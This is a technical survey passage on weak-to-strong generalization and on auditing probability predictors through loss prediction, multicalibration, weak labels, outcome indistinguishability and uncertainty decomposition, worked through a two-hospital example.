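*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops the idea that the teacher only has to draw out what the strong model has already learned. Its theory shows that, if training stops early enough, the strong model can learn the feature the task depends on from weak labels and keep what it learned earlier about other tasks. Burns and colleagues had suggested much the same explanation for their results.

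Several other accounts also depend on stopping early. In the simplified model of *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), when weak labels are plentiful, the student at some point in training gives the true answer for every training example, including those with a wrong label. At that point, every disagreement with the teacher on the training data is the teacher's mistake. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) shows that a student that overfits to unlimited weak labels converges to its teacher's performance. Its disagreements with the teacher disappear as it acquires the teacher's errors, so close agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student can also acquire the teacher's calibration error this way.

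These early-stopping accounts conflict with the assumption in Charikar and colleagues' theorem that the student fits the weak labels as closely as it can. A large network trained in full could usually fit them almost perfectly, and the theorem would then guarantee almost no gain. The theorem describes students with fixed inner layers better than it describes the fully fine-tuned models that Burns and colleagues studied, whose gains probably depended partly on limited training.

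*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its framework, both the strong model's earlier training data and the weak labels are biased. Training on any number of weak labels then fails to converge to the right answer, and mixing the two kinds of data generally doesn't help. The framework may be harsher than practice, but its results are consistent with Li and Cai's finding that more weak labels can't make up for having no true ones. Li and Cai also show that a modest number of true labels can be enough to decide whether training on the weak labels helps. That number depends on how much the weak labels leave undetermined rather than on the size of the student.

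## Can the audit be run without true outcomes?

Li and Cai found that weak labels can't make up for a lack of true ones when training a student. An auditor has the same problem, because it needs true outcomes to train a loss predictor and outcomes for other cases to measure the loss predictor's advantage. Gollakota and colleagues assume that all these cases come from one population. The advantage and the multicalibration error in their theorem are averages over that population, so the theorem implies nothing about any other.

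Suppose outcomes in the two-hospital example are available only at hospital A. An auditor there learns that the expected loss is 0.10 after a prediction of 0.8 and 0.22 after a prediction of 0.2. On A's patients, these estimates are better than the self-estimate by 0.0036. At B the two losses are reversed, so the same estimates are worse than the self-estimate by 0.0108, three times their advantage at A. The labelled cases therefore have to resemble the cases the auditor cares about, but outcomes often exist only for some cases, such as patients who came back for a follow-up.

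### How many outcomes an audit needs

The calculation in this part uses elementary statistics and does not come from any of the papers. For each patient, let $D$ be the squared error of the self-estimate minus the squared error of the loss predictor, so that the average of $D$ is the advantage. With $\delta$ again standing for the loss predictor's departure from the self-estimate,

$$D = 2\,\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)-\delta^2.$$

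In the two-hospital example, the ideal loss predictor has $\delta=\pm0.06$ and the slope is $\pm0.6$. When the outcome changes from 0 to 1, $D$ therefore changes by 2 × 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.072. An outcome with true rate $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, which is 0.09 for a rate of 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.21 for a rate of 0.7 or 0.3. The average is 0.15, so

$$\text{Var}(D)=0.072^2\times0.15\approx0.00078,$$

and the standard deviation is about 0.028. (The mean of $D$ is 0.0036 in all four rows, so differences between rows add no variance.) With $n$ patients the standard error is $0.028/\sqrt n$, and the expected advantage of 0.0036 equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 240.

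Even then, the measured advantage will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. For an 80% chance, the auditor needs about 480 patients.

The 240 patients are four times the 60 needed to test the residuals by hospital, because the term $-\delta^2$ in the formula for $D$ halves the average without reducing the noise. An auditor who already has a loss predictor can instead check whether the witness it generates, the average of $\delta H'(p)(y-p)$, is above zero, which also takes 60 patients for the two hospitals. The auditor needs all 240 only to find out whether the loss estimates are better than the predictor's own.

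These figures leave out training. If the auditor estimates the loss in each of the four rows by averaging past losses, the noise in those averages adds about $0.216/n$ to its squared error, where $n$ is the number of training patients. With 60 training patients this cancels the whole advantage, and with 240 it cancels a quarter. Smaller errors are also much harder to detect. If the strong predictor were off by 0.05 instead of 0.1, measuring the advantage would take about 1,000 patients instead of 240.

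### Using the weak model's predictions as outcomes

An auditor without outcomes might use the weak model's predictions instead, as weak-to-strong training does. The table shows the results for the weak model whose only input is the hospital.

| Hospital | Strong prediction | Weak prediction | True rate | True rate minus strong | Weak minus strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
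| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The audit reports that the strong model's prediction of 0.8 at hospital A is too high and its prediction of 0.2 at B is too low, but the true errors are in the opposite direction. In the other two rows the direction is right, but the reported error is four times too large. Even if the strong model returned the true rates, the audit would report an error of 0.3 in every row.

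An auditor that treats the weak predictions as true rates also misestimates losses. It estimates the strong model's loss at 0.28 where it is 0.10 and at 0.40 where it is 0.22. It would calculate its own advantage as 0.036, ten times the maximum possible for any auditor with these features. Its advantage measured against real outcomes is about −0.029.

But one test still gives the correct answer. With a weight of 1 at hospital A and −1 at B, the average of the last column is 0.1, the same as with true outcomes. This follows from an identity that holds for any test $c$:

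$$\mathbb{E}[c\,(w-s)]=\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-s)]-\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-w)].$$

The left side is the audit with weak labels, and the first term on the right is the audit with true outcomes. The two agree if the weak model itself passes the test. The weak model predicts the correct average at each hospital, so it passes any test that depends only on the hospital. It fails tests that depend on the strong prediction, because it does not distinguish patients with a true rate of 0.9 from those with a rate of 0.3.

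So a weak model can replace outcomes only on tests where it has been shown to be right on average, and showing this takes outcomes. In the example, the 0.6 and 0.4 summarize past outcomes at the two hospitals. The result also depends on the weak model giving probabilities. If it answers only "yes" at A and "no" at B, the hospital test returns 0.5 instead of 0.1.

### Labels that carry partial information

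Other kinds of weak label have a known relation to the outcome, which makes it possible to correct for what they leave out. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, work out these corrections for multicalibration. In one common case, the auditor has a sample of *positives*, meaning cases whose outcome is known to be 1, and a large number of cases with no label. If $\pi$ is the overall rate of positives, then for any test $c$

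$$\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-p)]=\pi\,\mathbb{E}[c\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[c\,p].$$

The first average on the right can be computed from positives alone, and the second without any outcomes. At the two hospitals, half of all patients fall ill, and 60% of the ill are at A. The hospital test averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 among the ill, which we multiply by the half of patients who fall ill to get 0.1. The second term is zero because the average prediction is the same at both hospitals. The formula therefore gives the error of 0.1 without using any patients known to be healthy. If unlabelled patients are plentiful, about 96 confirmed cases put the result two standard errors from zero, compared with 60 patients if we know whether each one fell ill.

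The same correction works for loss prediction, which Futami and Ishida do not discuss. The average of $D$ depends on outcomes only through the average of $\delta H'(p)(y-p)$, which can be corrected like any other test.

The next table lists the main kinds of weak label that they cover.

| What the auditor has | What it must also know | When the correction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Some positives, and unlabelled cases | The overall rate of positives | The known positives are not typical of all positives |
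| Two unlabelled groups | The share of positives in each group, and the overall rate | The two shares are equal, or the positives in one group differ from those in the other |
| Positives only, each with its true probability | The overall rate | The probabilities are wrong |
| Unlabelled cases, each with its true probability | Nothing more | The probabilities are wrong |
| Pairs known to have the same outcome, or opposite outcomes | The overall rate | The overall rate is one half |

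How much a wrong assumption matters depends on the kind of label. With positives and unlabelled cases, an error in the overall rate changes a test's result by no more than the error itself. An unrepresentative sample can distort the result more. If hospital A tests more patients, so that 70% of the confirmed cases come from A, the formula gives 0.2 instead of 0.1.

With two unlabelled groups, the correction divides by the difference between their shares of positives. If the auditor estimates the shares at 80% and 20%, and each estimate is off by three percentage points, Futami and Ishida's bound allows an error of up to 0.2 in the result, twice the error at the two hospitals. Reducing the difference from 60 points to 10 also multiplies the number of cases needed by 36.

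Positives with probabilities are the most fragile option because the correction divides by each probability. For example, with half of all cases positive, some probabilities as low as 0.1, and stated probabilities wrong by up to 0.02, the bound on the error is 1, so it is uninformative.

### How well the corrections worked

Futami and Ishida tested the corrections on four public datasets about income, credit-card default, mortgage applications and health care use. They generated weak labels from the true ones and compared audits run with each. When the weak data consisted of positives and unlabelled cases, or of two unlabelled groups, the estimated multicalibration error was mostly close to the error computed from true labels. Several estimates were far from it when the data consisted of positives with probabilities.

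The researchers designed the experiment so that most of the assumptions held. They computed the overall rate from the hidden labels and chose the shares in the two groups. The probabilities were the exception because they came from another trained model, and the estimates that used them were the worst. On artificial data with exact probabilities, the same correction worked as predicted. The results therefore show that the corrections work when their assumptions hold, but give little evidence of how often they do.

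Weak labels can also replace true ones in the usual repair, which corrects one failed test after another. The repair still needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ cases to guarantee a multicalibration error of $\varepsilon$. This bound is much too conservative for planning a study. For the two hospitals, with a separate test for each hospital and prediction and $\varepsilon=0.02$, it requires about 69 million unlabelled patients.

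In practice, far fewer cases were enough to help. Repairs based on weak labels improved some predictors trained on true labels. Predictors trained on weak labels started with larger errors and had more to gain. Repairs also helped larger networks that classified online comments and photographs of faces, without a large loss of accuracy. Some of these comparisons favor the approach, though, because they depend on choices that a user without true labels couldn't make. In one, the repair method was chosen from three by results on true validation labels, and in another, the reported result came from whichever method gave the largest improvement.

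Suppose the cases are a strong model's answers to questions nobody can check, and a positive is a wrong answer. Mistakes discovered later look like labelled positives, and the unchecked answers look like unlabelled cases. But the mistakes people discover are probably the more obvious ones, and nobody knows the overall rate of mistakes. Sorting the answers by whether a weaker model disagrees would give two groups with different shares of mistakes, but we can't know those shares without outcomes. The groups would also contain different kinds of mistakes, since the mistakes both models make would fall in the group where they agree.

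Pairs with opposite outcomes are easier to obtain, because exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. But in a set of such pairs, exactly half the statements are true, and the correction for pairs fails only at that rate. It fails there because exchanging "true" and "false" throughout would leave the data unchanged.

### Calibration inherited from a weak teacher

If the strong model learned from a weak teacher, and the teacher is known to be well calibrated, perhaps nobody needs to check the student separately. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, state a theorem to this effect. Let $\text{CE}$ be a model's calibration error and $d$ the average Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(w\,\|\,s)$, with the teacher's prediction first. For yes-or-no outcomes the theorem is

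$$|\,\text{CE}(s)-\text{CE}(w)\,|\le\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}.$$

If $d$ is 0.01, the student's calibration error should be within 0.1 of the teacher's.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the teacher predicts 0.5 for every patient at the two hospitals, which is calibrated because half of them fall ill. A student that has learned a little from the medical evidence predicts 0.51 for the patients whose true rate averages 0.8, and 0.49 for the others. Here $d$ is about 0.0002, so by the theorem the student's calibration error should be at most 0.014. The actual error is 0.29, because 80% of the patients with a prediction of 0.51 fall ill.

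A similar result does hold if we measure calibration only with tests whose weights change gradually, so that moving a prediction by $t$ changes its weight by at most $t$. The weighted residual then changes by at most $2t$. The average distance between the two models' predictions is at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$, so their calibration errors on these tests differ by at most twice that. In the example, the student's error on these tests is only about 0.003, because they give 0.51 and 0.49 nearly the same weight.

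The repaired version needs no outcomes to measure $d$, but checking that the teacher is calibrated on the same population does require them. A teacher checked on easy questions may be badly calibrated on hard ones. The result is also useful only when the student's predictions nearly match its teacher's. For the weak and strong predictors at the two hospitals, $d$ is about 0.24 and the limit is 0.93, which rules out almost nothing. A student that inherits good calibration can still be wrong about each hospital, as the strong predictor is.

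Yao and colleagues also measured calibration in small student language models, with up to about a billion parameters, trained to pick the more harmless of two replies. Larger students had larger calibration errors. As the teacher's size increased, the student's calibration error fell and then rose. They suggest this reflects a tradeoff between the teacher's calibration and how closely the student copies it. They could see the pattern only because they had human preferences to compare with.

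### Improving the weak labels with the strong model

The strong model might also be able to correct the weak labels before anyone uses them. In *label refinement*, it sees a question with one or more weak answers and writes a new answer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* studies this method and assumes that every answer comes from one of several hidden *concepts*, such as a persona or a way of solving a problem. In this setup, the strong model already has the right concept but uses it too rarely. The right concept appears as often as it should in the weak labels, but they also contain the weak model's mistakes.

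Refinement avoids many of the mistakes that training on the weak labels would copy, because the strong model writes the new answers, but some answers still follow the wrong concept. Suppose the strong model answers plainly 20% of the time and formally 80%, and we want it always to answer plainly. If a weak answer is ten times as likely under the plain style, a strong model that reasons correctly from it will answer plainly about 71% of the time. Two such weak answers raise this to 96%. The remaining error never disappears, but it can be small when the concepts are easy to tell apart. It is large when the weak model's mistakes make its answers look like another concept.

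The paper also describes an idealized procedure that does converge to the target. It identifies the concepts in the strong model's answers and in the weak labels, matches them up, and then uses the strong model's version of each concept as often as that concept appears in the weak labels. This requires that the data determine the concepts, that the strong model's version of the right concept has no errors, and that each concept in the weak labels resembles its counterpart in the strong model more than any other.

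In a small experiment, the strong model, GPT-4o-mini, had to learn a persona from the answers of four smaller models. Training on the weak answers transferred the persona but lowered accuracy, while refinement kept accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A simple version of the matching procedure transferred the persona and kept accuracy. It sorted the strong model's own answers into clusters and trained the model on the cluster closest to the weak answers.

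A persona suits this method well because anyone can recognize an answer's style by reading it, whether or not the answer is correct. When the weak labels have to convey which answers are correct, a weak model that makes a consistent mistake may lead the procedure to a cluster of strong answers with the same mistake. Without true outcomes, nothing in the data would distinguish that cluster from the correct one.

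## What follows when the auditor finds a pattern, and when it finds none?

An auditor that finds a pattern in the predictor's errors, and has true outcomes to confirm it, can use it to correct the predictions. As in the proof about large networks, if the predictor fails a test $c$ by $b$, adding $b\,c$ to each prediction lowers the squared loss by at least $b^2$. In the two-hospital example, the test is 1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B, and $b$ is 0.1. The correction changes A's predictions from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.3, and B's to 0.7 and 0.1. These are the true rates, and the squared loss falls from 0.16 to 0.15.

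A step of $b$ is safe for any test with values from −1 to 1, but it can be far too small. If the auditor takes its test from the ideal loss predictor, the test is $\delta H'(p)$, which equals 0.036 at A and −0.036 at B. The predictor fails it by 0.0036, so the safe step would change each prediction by only about 0.0001. The auditor can choose a better multiple. Adding $t\,c$ to the predictions lowers the squared loss by

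$$2t\,\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-p)]-t^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2],$$

which is largest when $t=\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-p)]/\mathbb{E}[c^2]$. Here $t$ is about 2.8, and 2.8 × 0.036 gives the full correction of 0.1. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, choose the step in the same way, separately for each group of cases that share a prediction.

An auditor with loss estimates can also solve for the corrected probability directly. The best loss estimate is $H(p)+(q-p)H'(p)$, so an estimate $f$ implies

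$$q=p+\frac{f-H(p)}{H'(p)}.$$

For hospital A and a prediction of 0.8, the corrected probability is 0.8 + (−0.06)/(−0.6) = 0.9. Dividing by the slope is risky near a blind spot, where the slope is close to zero. At a prediction of 0.55 the slope is −0.1, so an error of 0.02 in the loss estimate becomes an error of 0.2 in the probability. Fitting the residuals avoids this problem.

Correcting the predictions for one group can make them worse for another. Suppose the predictions for younger patients are right on average because they are 0.1 too high for those at hospital A (10% of all patients) and 0.025 too low for those at hospital B (40%). Suppose also that A's predictions are 0.06 too low on average because of its older patients. Correcting A adds 0.06 to every prediction there, including those for younger patients, which were already too high. The predictions for younger patients are then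 0.012 too high on average.

The number of corrections is still limited, because each one lowers the squared loss and no predictor can have a lower loss than the true probabilities. If every correction uses a witness of size at least $b$, there can be at most $\mathbb{E}[(p-p^*)^2]/b^2$ of them. In the two-hospital example, the predictor's loss is 0.01 above the minimum, so there can be at most 25 corrections with witnesses of size 0.02 or more.

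### Keeping the auditor as a warning system

Instead of correcting the strong predictor, a hospital might run the loss predictor beside it and flag patients whose expected loss is high. In the two-hospital example, it would flag patients at A with a prediction of 0.2 and patients at B with a prediction of 0.8, because both groups have an expected loss of 0.22.

Suppose doctors treat anyone whose chance of illness is above 0.25. The flagged patients at B have a true rate of 0.7, so the doctors would treat them with or without the flag. The flagged patients at A have a true rate of 0.3 and should also be treated, but their prediction of 0.2 is below the threshold. From the flag, the doctors learn that this prediction is less reliable than it looks, but not that it is too low. With the corrected prediction of 0.3, the doctors would treat these patients without extra review.

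Any loss predictor with an advantage already contains a witness, so building a good loss predictor is most of the work of repairing the original predictor. If the loss predictor keeps its advantage year after year, the original predictions still leave out information that the auditor's features contain.

Once the hospital corrects the predictions, the self-estimates are all correct, at 0.09 for predictions of 0.9 or 0.1 and at 0.21 for predictions of 0.7 or 0.3. The old loss predictor still estimates 0.10 and 0.22, so its advantage over the self-estimates is now −0.0001. The hospital can use the corrected probabilities instead of the loss predictor to identify which patients have the higher expected loss.

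The hospital can make this correction without the provider's help, because it needs only the prediction and the hospital's name. It may still want to keep an auditor, since patients and treatments change, and if the auditor regained its advantage, that would be a sign that the correction is out of date. A hospital may also not be allowed to change the predictions it receives, and in that case the auditor's flags are still of some use.

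### One predictor for many losses

A predictor that survives an audit under one loss may fail under another, because each loss weights the errors by a different slope $H'(p)$. Theorem 5.3 of Gollakota and colleagues covers many losses at once. It applies to every proper loss that has values between 0 and 1 and is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that the loss never changes by more than the prediction does. For a class $F$ of loss predictors and two tolerances $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, the theorem gives an algorithm that, with high probability, produces a predictor for which

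$$\max_{\text{loss}}\;\max_{f\in F}\;\text{adv}(f)\le 16\alpha+4\varepsilon.$$

Each user can then compute a self-estimate of their own loss, and no loss predictor in $F$ can improve on it by more than this amount.

There are infinitely many such losses, but the algorithm needs only a short list of weights. The slope at $v$ is the loss when $y=1$ minus the loss when $y=0$, so for a 1-Lipschitz loss it changes at most twice as fast as $v$. A step function with steps $\varepsilon/2$ wide can therefore stay within $\varepsilon$ of any of these slopes, and the steps can be in the same places for every loss. Gollakota and colleagues use a lemma by Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, which shows that weighted sums of about $2/\varepsilon$ fixed functions can approximate every slope, with coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 4.

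The theorem assumes access to a *weak agnostic learner* for $F$, a procedure that receives cases, each with a target number, and looks for a function in $F$ that correlates with the target. If some function's average product with the target is at least $\alpha$, the learner must return one whose average product is at least $\alpha/2$. Otherwise, it may return nothing. The learner is "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that $F$ contains a good model of the target, and "weak" because a slight correlation is enough. Gollakota and colleagues argue that training a loss predictor from $F$ requires something like this anyway.

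The algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone. It multiplies the residuals $y-p$ by one of the fixed functions $g(p)$ and gives the products to the learner as the target. If the learner returns a function $f$, the algorithm adds $\frac{\alpha}{2}\,f\,g(p)$ to the predictions, clips them, and begins again. It stops when the learner returns nothing for any of the fixed functions. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by at least $\alpha^2/4$ in mean squared distance, so there can be at most $4/\alpha^2$ corrections. (Predictions of 0.5 are never more than 0.25 away in mean squared distance, so $1/\alpha^2$ is also a valid limit.)

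The 16 in the bound is the product of three constants. The original theorem limits the advantage to twice the multicalibration error. Each test in that theorem is the difference between two products of the kind the algorithm checks, which gives another factor of 2. The weights on the fixed functions give a factor of 4.

The guarantee is much too loose to use for planning. Squared loss changes up to twice as fast as the prediction, so the theorem covers it only after it is halved, which divides its advantages by four. The advantage of 0.0036 at the two hospitals becomes 0.0009. To exclude an advantage that small, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00006, and the proof would then allow more than 300 million corrections, although one is enough. The theorem is more useful for showing that a provider can, in principle, serve users with very different losses from a single set of probabilities.

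Later work has reduced the number of cases needed to train such predictors. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove that for any finite list of tests, on the order of $\log(\text{number of tests})/\varepsilon^2$ cases are enough to train a predictor that fails none of them by more than $\varepsilon$. For 1,000 tests and an error of 0.01, this is about 70,000 cases, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Under the stricter definition of multicalibration, which adds up the errors over all predicted values, their method needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases, which is the best possible rate.

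Earlier methods reached that rate only by randomizing each prediction, so two identical patients could receive different probabilities. Fixing the random choices in advance doesn't always preserve calibration. Suppose half of all patients are certain to fall ill and the other half are certain not to. A randomized predictor gives the first kind a probability of 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but one that always gives the same one of these two values to every patient of a kind has a calibration error of at least 1/6.

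### What it means to pass

When the weak agnostic learner finds no pattern, there is a limit to how much any loss predictor in the class could gain on that population. The predictions may still be far from the true probabilities.

An audit can favor the worse of two predictors. If the auditor's features are the hospital and the prediction, the strong predictor, whose squared loss is 0.16, fails. The weak model, which predicts only each hospital's average and has a squared loss of 0.24, passes every test.

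Passing the auditor's tests can also take a much smaller predictor than being right. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) measure the size of a test or predictor by the size of the circuit, a network of simple logical operations, that computes it. They prove that some predictor of size proportional to $s/\varepsilon^2$ passes every test of size $s$ to within $\varepsilon$. This holds however complicated the process behind the outcomes is, so a predictor can pass without capturing most of that process.

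The auditor's access to the predictor makes a large difference. The $s/\varepsilon^2$ bound covers tests that use only a case, its outcome and its prediction. If a test may also run the predictor on $q$ other cases of its choice, the predictor size that Dwork and colleagues prove sufficient grows to $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. They also show, under plausible assumptions about efficient computation, that the computation needed to pass such tests must grow faster than any polynomial in $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$. They take this as an argument for letting auditors query risk-prediction tools, such as those used in courts, instead of giving them only records of past predictions.

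### Outcomes that only a key holder can predict

Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient procedure can tell the two halves apart. Anyone with limited computing power can then do no better than predict 0.5 for everyone, although every true probability is 0 or 1.

Cryptography provides a way to build such a population. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), crediting Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali with the idea, describes a *pseudorandom function* as a family of functions indexed by a secret key. Someone without the key can't efficiently distinguish a randomly chosen member of the family from a truly random function. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them.

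Suppose a pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each patient's record into a number between 0 and 1, and the patient falls ill if the number is below 0.7. About 70% of patients fall ill. A predictor that always returns 0.7 has an average squared loss of about 0.21, which matches its self-estimate. Someone with the key can predict every outcome from the records, for a loss of 0.

No efficient auditor without the key can find anything wrong with this predictor. Suppose such an auditor could use past patients to build a test that the predictor fails by 0.01. If the function were truly random, a new patient's outcome would be unrelated to what the auditor had learned, and the test would average about zero on new patients. An average of 0.01 would therefore distinguish the function from a random one, and about 8,400 new patients would be enough to put that average two standard errors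 from zero. Such a test would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function.

A good test does exist, though. A program with the key built in can return 1 for patients who will fall ill and −1 for the others, and the predictor fails this test by 0.42. A loss predictor with the key has an advantage of 0.0336. The key is short, so if $F$ contains all programs up to some modest size, it contains this loss predictor, and the predictor is far from multicalibrated on the tests that $F$ generates. But nobody can find the loss predictor by training on past cases, so the weak agnostic learner that Theorem 5.3 assumes can't run efficiently for such a class. When an auditor trained by ordinary means finds nothing, its class may still contain a much better auditor that training missed.

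Real diseases don't involve encryption, and real errors are usually easier to find than the ones in this example. But the example shows that a predictor can be inaccurate even if many capable auditors have found no fault with it.

### When passing does imply accuracy

Globus-Harris and colleagues identify exactly which classes of tests are rich enough that a predictor that passes them must be accurate. They use the stricter form of multicalibration, which applies each test separately to every group of cases that share a prediction. They assume that shifting or rescaling any test in the class gives another test in the class.

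The class satisfies the *weak learning condition* if, on every set of cases where the true probabilities predict outcomes better in squared error than any constant, at least one function in the class also predicts better than any constant, even if only slightly. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that every predictor that is multicalibrated for the class has the lowest possible squared loss if and only if the class satisfies this condition.

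For one direction, if the predictor is calibrated but not optimal, then for some prediction $v$ the true probabilities vary among the cases that receive it, so they predict these cases better than the constant $v$ does. By the condition, some function in the class also does better than $v$. That function must correlate with the residuals, so the predictor fails a test.

Conversely, suppose the condition fails on some set. Then the true probabilities vary within the set, but no function in the class predicts better there than the set's average outcome. A predictor that returns this average on the set and the true probability everywhere else passes every test but isn't optimal.

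The number of tests matters much less than their relation to the outcome. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a constant prediction of the average outcome will approximately pass a very large number of tests on randomly chosen groups. In the two-hospital example, tests on the hospital fail the condition because they can't distinguish the patients at A with a true rate of 0.9 from those with 0.3. With the keyed outcomes, any class of tests without the key fails the condition on the whole population.

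This condition is hard to verify because it refers to the true probabilities on every possible set of cases. A second theorem makes the condition easier to establish by replacing these probabilities with a richer class of models. If the test class can beat a constant prediction on every set of cases where the richer class can, a predictor that passes the tests is also multicalibrated for the richer class, and its squared loss is no higher than that of the best model in that class.

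For example, the richer class could contain all weighted sums of a patient's measurements, and the test class only shifted and rescaled versions of single measurements, such as age or blood pressure. If a weighted sum predicts the outcome better than a constant on some set of patients, it must correlate with the outcome there, and so must at least one of the measurements in it. The test class therefore satisfies the condition relative to the richer class. A predictor that passes every single-measurement test within each group of patients who share a prediction is at least as accurate as the best linear regression on all the measurements.

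Globus-Harris and colleagues also tried several classes of simple models on artificial surfaces with two inputs and a million cases. Decision trees with a single question were enough to reconstruct a surface of four cones after 199 rounds of correction. On a hillier surface, every class worked except linear regression, which gave a noisy result.

### What remains hard for the auditor

When the class isn't rich enough to guarantee accuracy, a clean audit still describes how the remaining uncertainty looks to the auditor. Take a large group of patients with a prediction of $v$, of whom a fraction $v$ fall ill. Then for any test,

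$$\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-v)]=v(1-v)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[c\mid y=0]\big).$$

If the average on the left is at most 0.01 and $v$ is 0.7, the test's average differs by less than 0.05 between the patients who fall ill and those who don't, so no auditor in the class can distinguish the two groups well.

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, show that for any yes-or-no outcome and any class of models, a fairly simple rule can divide the cases into on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ groups that are multicalibrated for the class. Each group of more than a minimum size contains a *hardcore set*, a subset on which no model in the class does much better than guessing. If a fraction $v$ of the group has the outcome and $m$ is the smaller of $v$ and $1-v$, the hardcore set makes up at least a fraction $2m$ of the group, and every model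 in the class is wrong on at least about a fraction $\frac12-\varepsilon/m$ of the set.

Suppose a thousand patients have a prediction of 0.7, and 700 of them fall ill. We can picture the hardcore set as the 300 who stay healthy and 300 of those who fall ill. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, every model in the class is wrong about at least 46% of these 600 patients. The other 400 all fall ill, but the auditor can't tell which patients these are, since a test that picked them out would show that 0.7 was too low for them.

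Impagliazzo's original hardcore lemma, from 1995, assumes that every fairly simple model makes at least some fixed share of mistakes on the outcome, and shows that the mistakes can be traced to one large hardcore set. Casacuberta and colleagues drop this assumption, so their result applies to any outcome, including the keyed one. The hardness is always relative to the class of models, so the same patients might be easy to predict with a richer class.

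### Separating chance from ignorance

An audit that finds no pattern leaves open whether a prediction of 0.7 reflects chance or the model's ignorance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell them apart using more than one outcome per case. In its example, a model gives some X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. With one label per scan, both situations produce an even mix of yes and no. With two independent labels per scan, the labels disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

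For squared loss, two independent labels per case are enough to measure how much of the loss comes from chance and how much from ignorance. Two labels for a case with true probability $p^*$ differ with probability $2p^*(1-p^*)$, so half the rate of disagreement is the average loss from chance. If the predictor is calibrated, subtracting this from the average self-estimate $v(1-v)$ leaves the average squared distance between the prediction and the true probability, which is the loss from ignorance.

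| Cases | Prediction | True probabilities | Two outcomes differ | Loss from chance | Loss from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous X-rays | 0.5 | All 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Clear X-rays the model can't sort | 0.5 | Half 0, half 1 | Never | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two hospitals | 0.8 | Half 0.9, half 0.7 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Keyed outcomes | 0.7 | 70% are 1, the rest 0 | Never | 0 | 0.21 |

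Repeated outcomes can therefore expose an error that no efficient auditor could find. If the keyed outcomes were random, two outcomes for the same record would differ 42% of the time, and the probability that ten pairs would all agree would be less than 1 in 200. Ten agreeing pairs therefore show that the predictor is missing information, but they don't help the auditor find the key.

Repeated outcomes are a much less efficient way to detect ignorance when it is slight. At the two hospitals, paired outcomes would differ 30% of the time, compared with 32% if everyone's true rate were 0.8. It takes about 2,100 pairs to put this gap two standard errors from zero, while an auditor who thinks to check the hospital needs about 60 patients.

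Ahdritz and colleagues build this idea into the predictor. A *higher-order* predictor returns a distribution over possible true probabilities instead of a single number. For the patients with a prediction of 0.8, it might return "0.9 for half of them and 0.7 for the other half". It is higher-order calibrated if, among all cases given the same distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Its estimate of the loss due to chance is then correct on average over those cases, whatever the population. With logarithmic loss, two labels per case are not enough, and the number needed grows with the required accuracy.

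They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by at least 50 people. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs with one label each, then divided the CIFAR-10H photographs into 100 groups by the classifier's answer and confidence. They used half of these photographs to estimate how much people disagreed in each group. On the other half, the estimates of chance became more accurate as the number of labels per photograph increased. The photographs with the largest share of ignorance mostly showed objects from odd angles or in close-up, which people recognized easily, while those with the largest share of chance were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

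The guarantee covers averages over a group, so the user can't use it to determine whether a particular photograph is ambiguous. The main obstacle is getting more than one label for the same case. It is easy to have many people label a photograph, but as Ahdritz and colleagues note, a patient's health outcome happens only once. A hospital could ask two doctors to read the same X-ray, but that measures how often doctors disagree, and two doctors who share a mistaken belief would agree.
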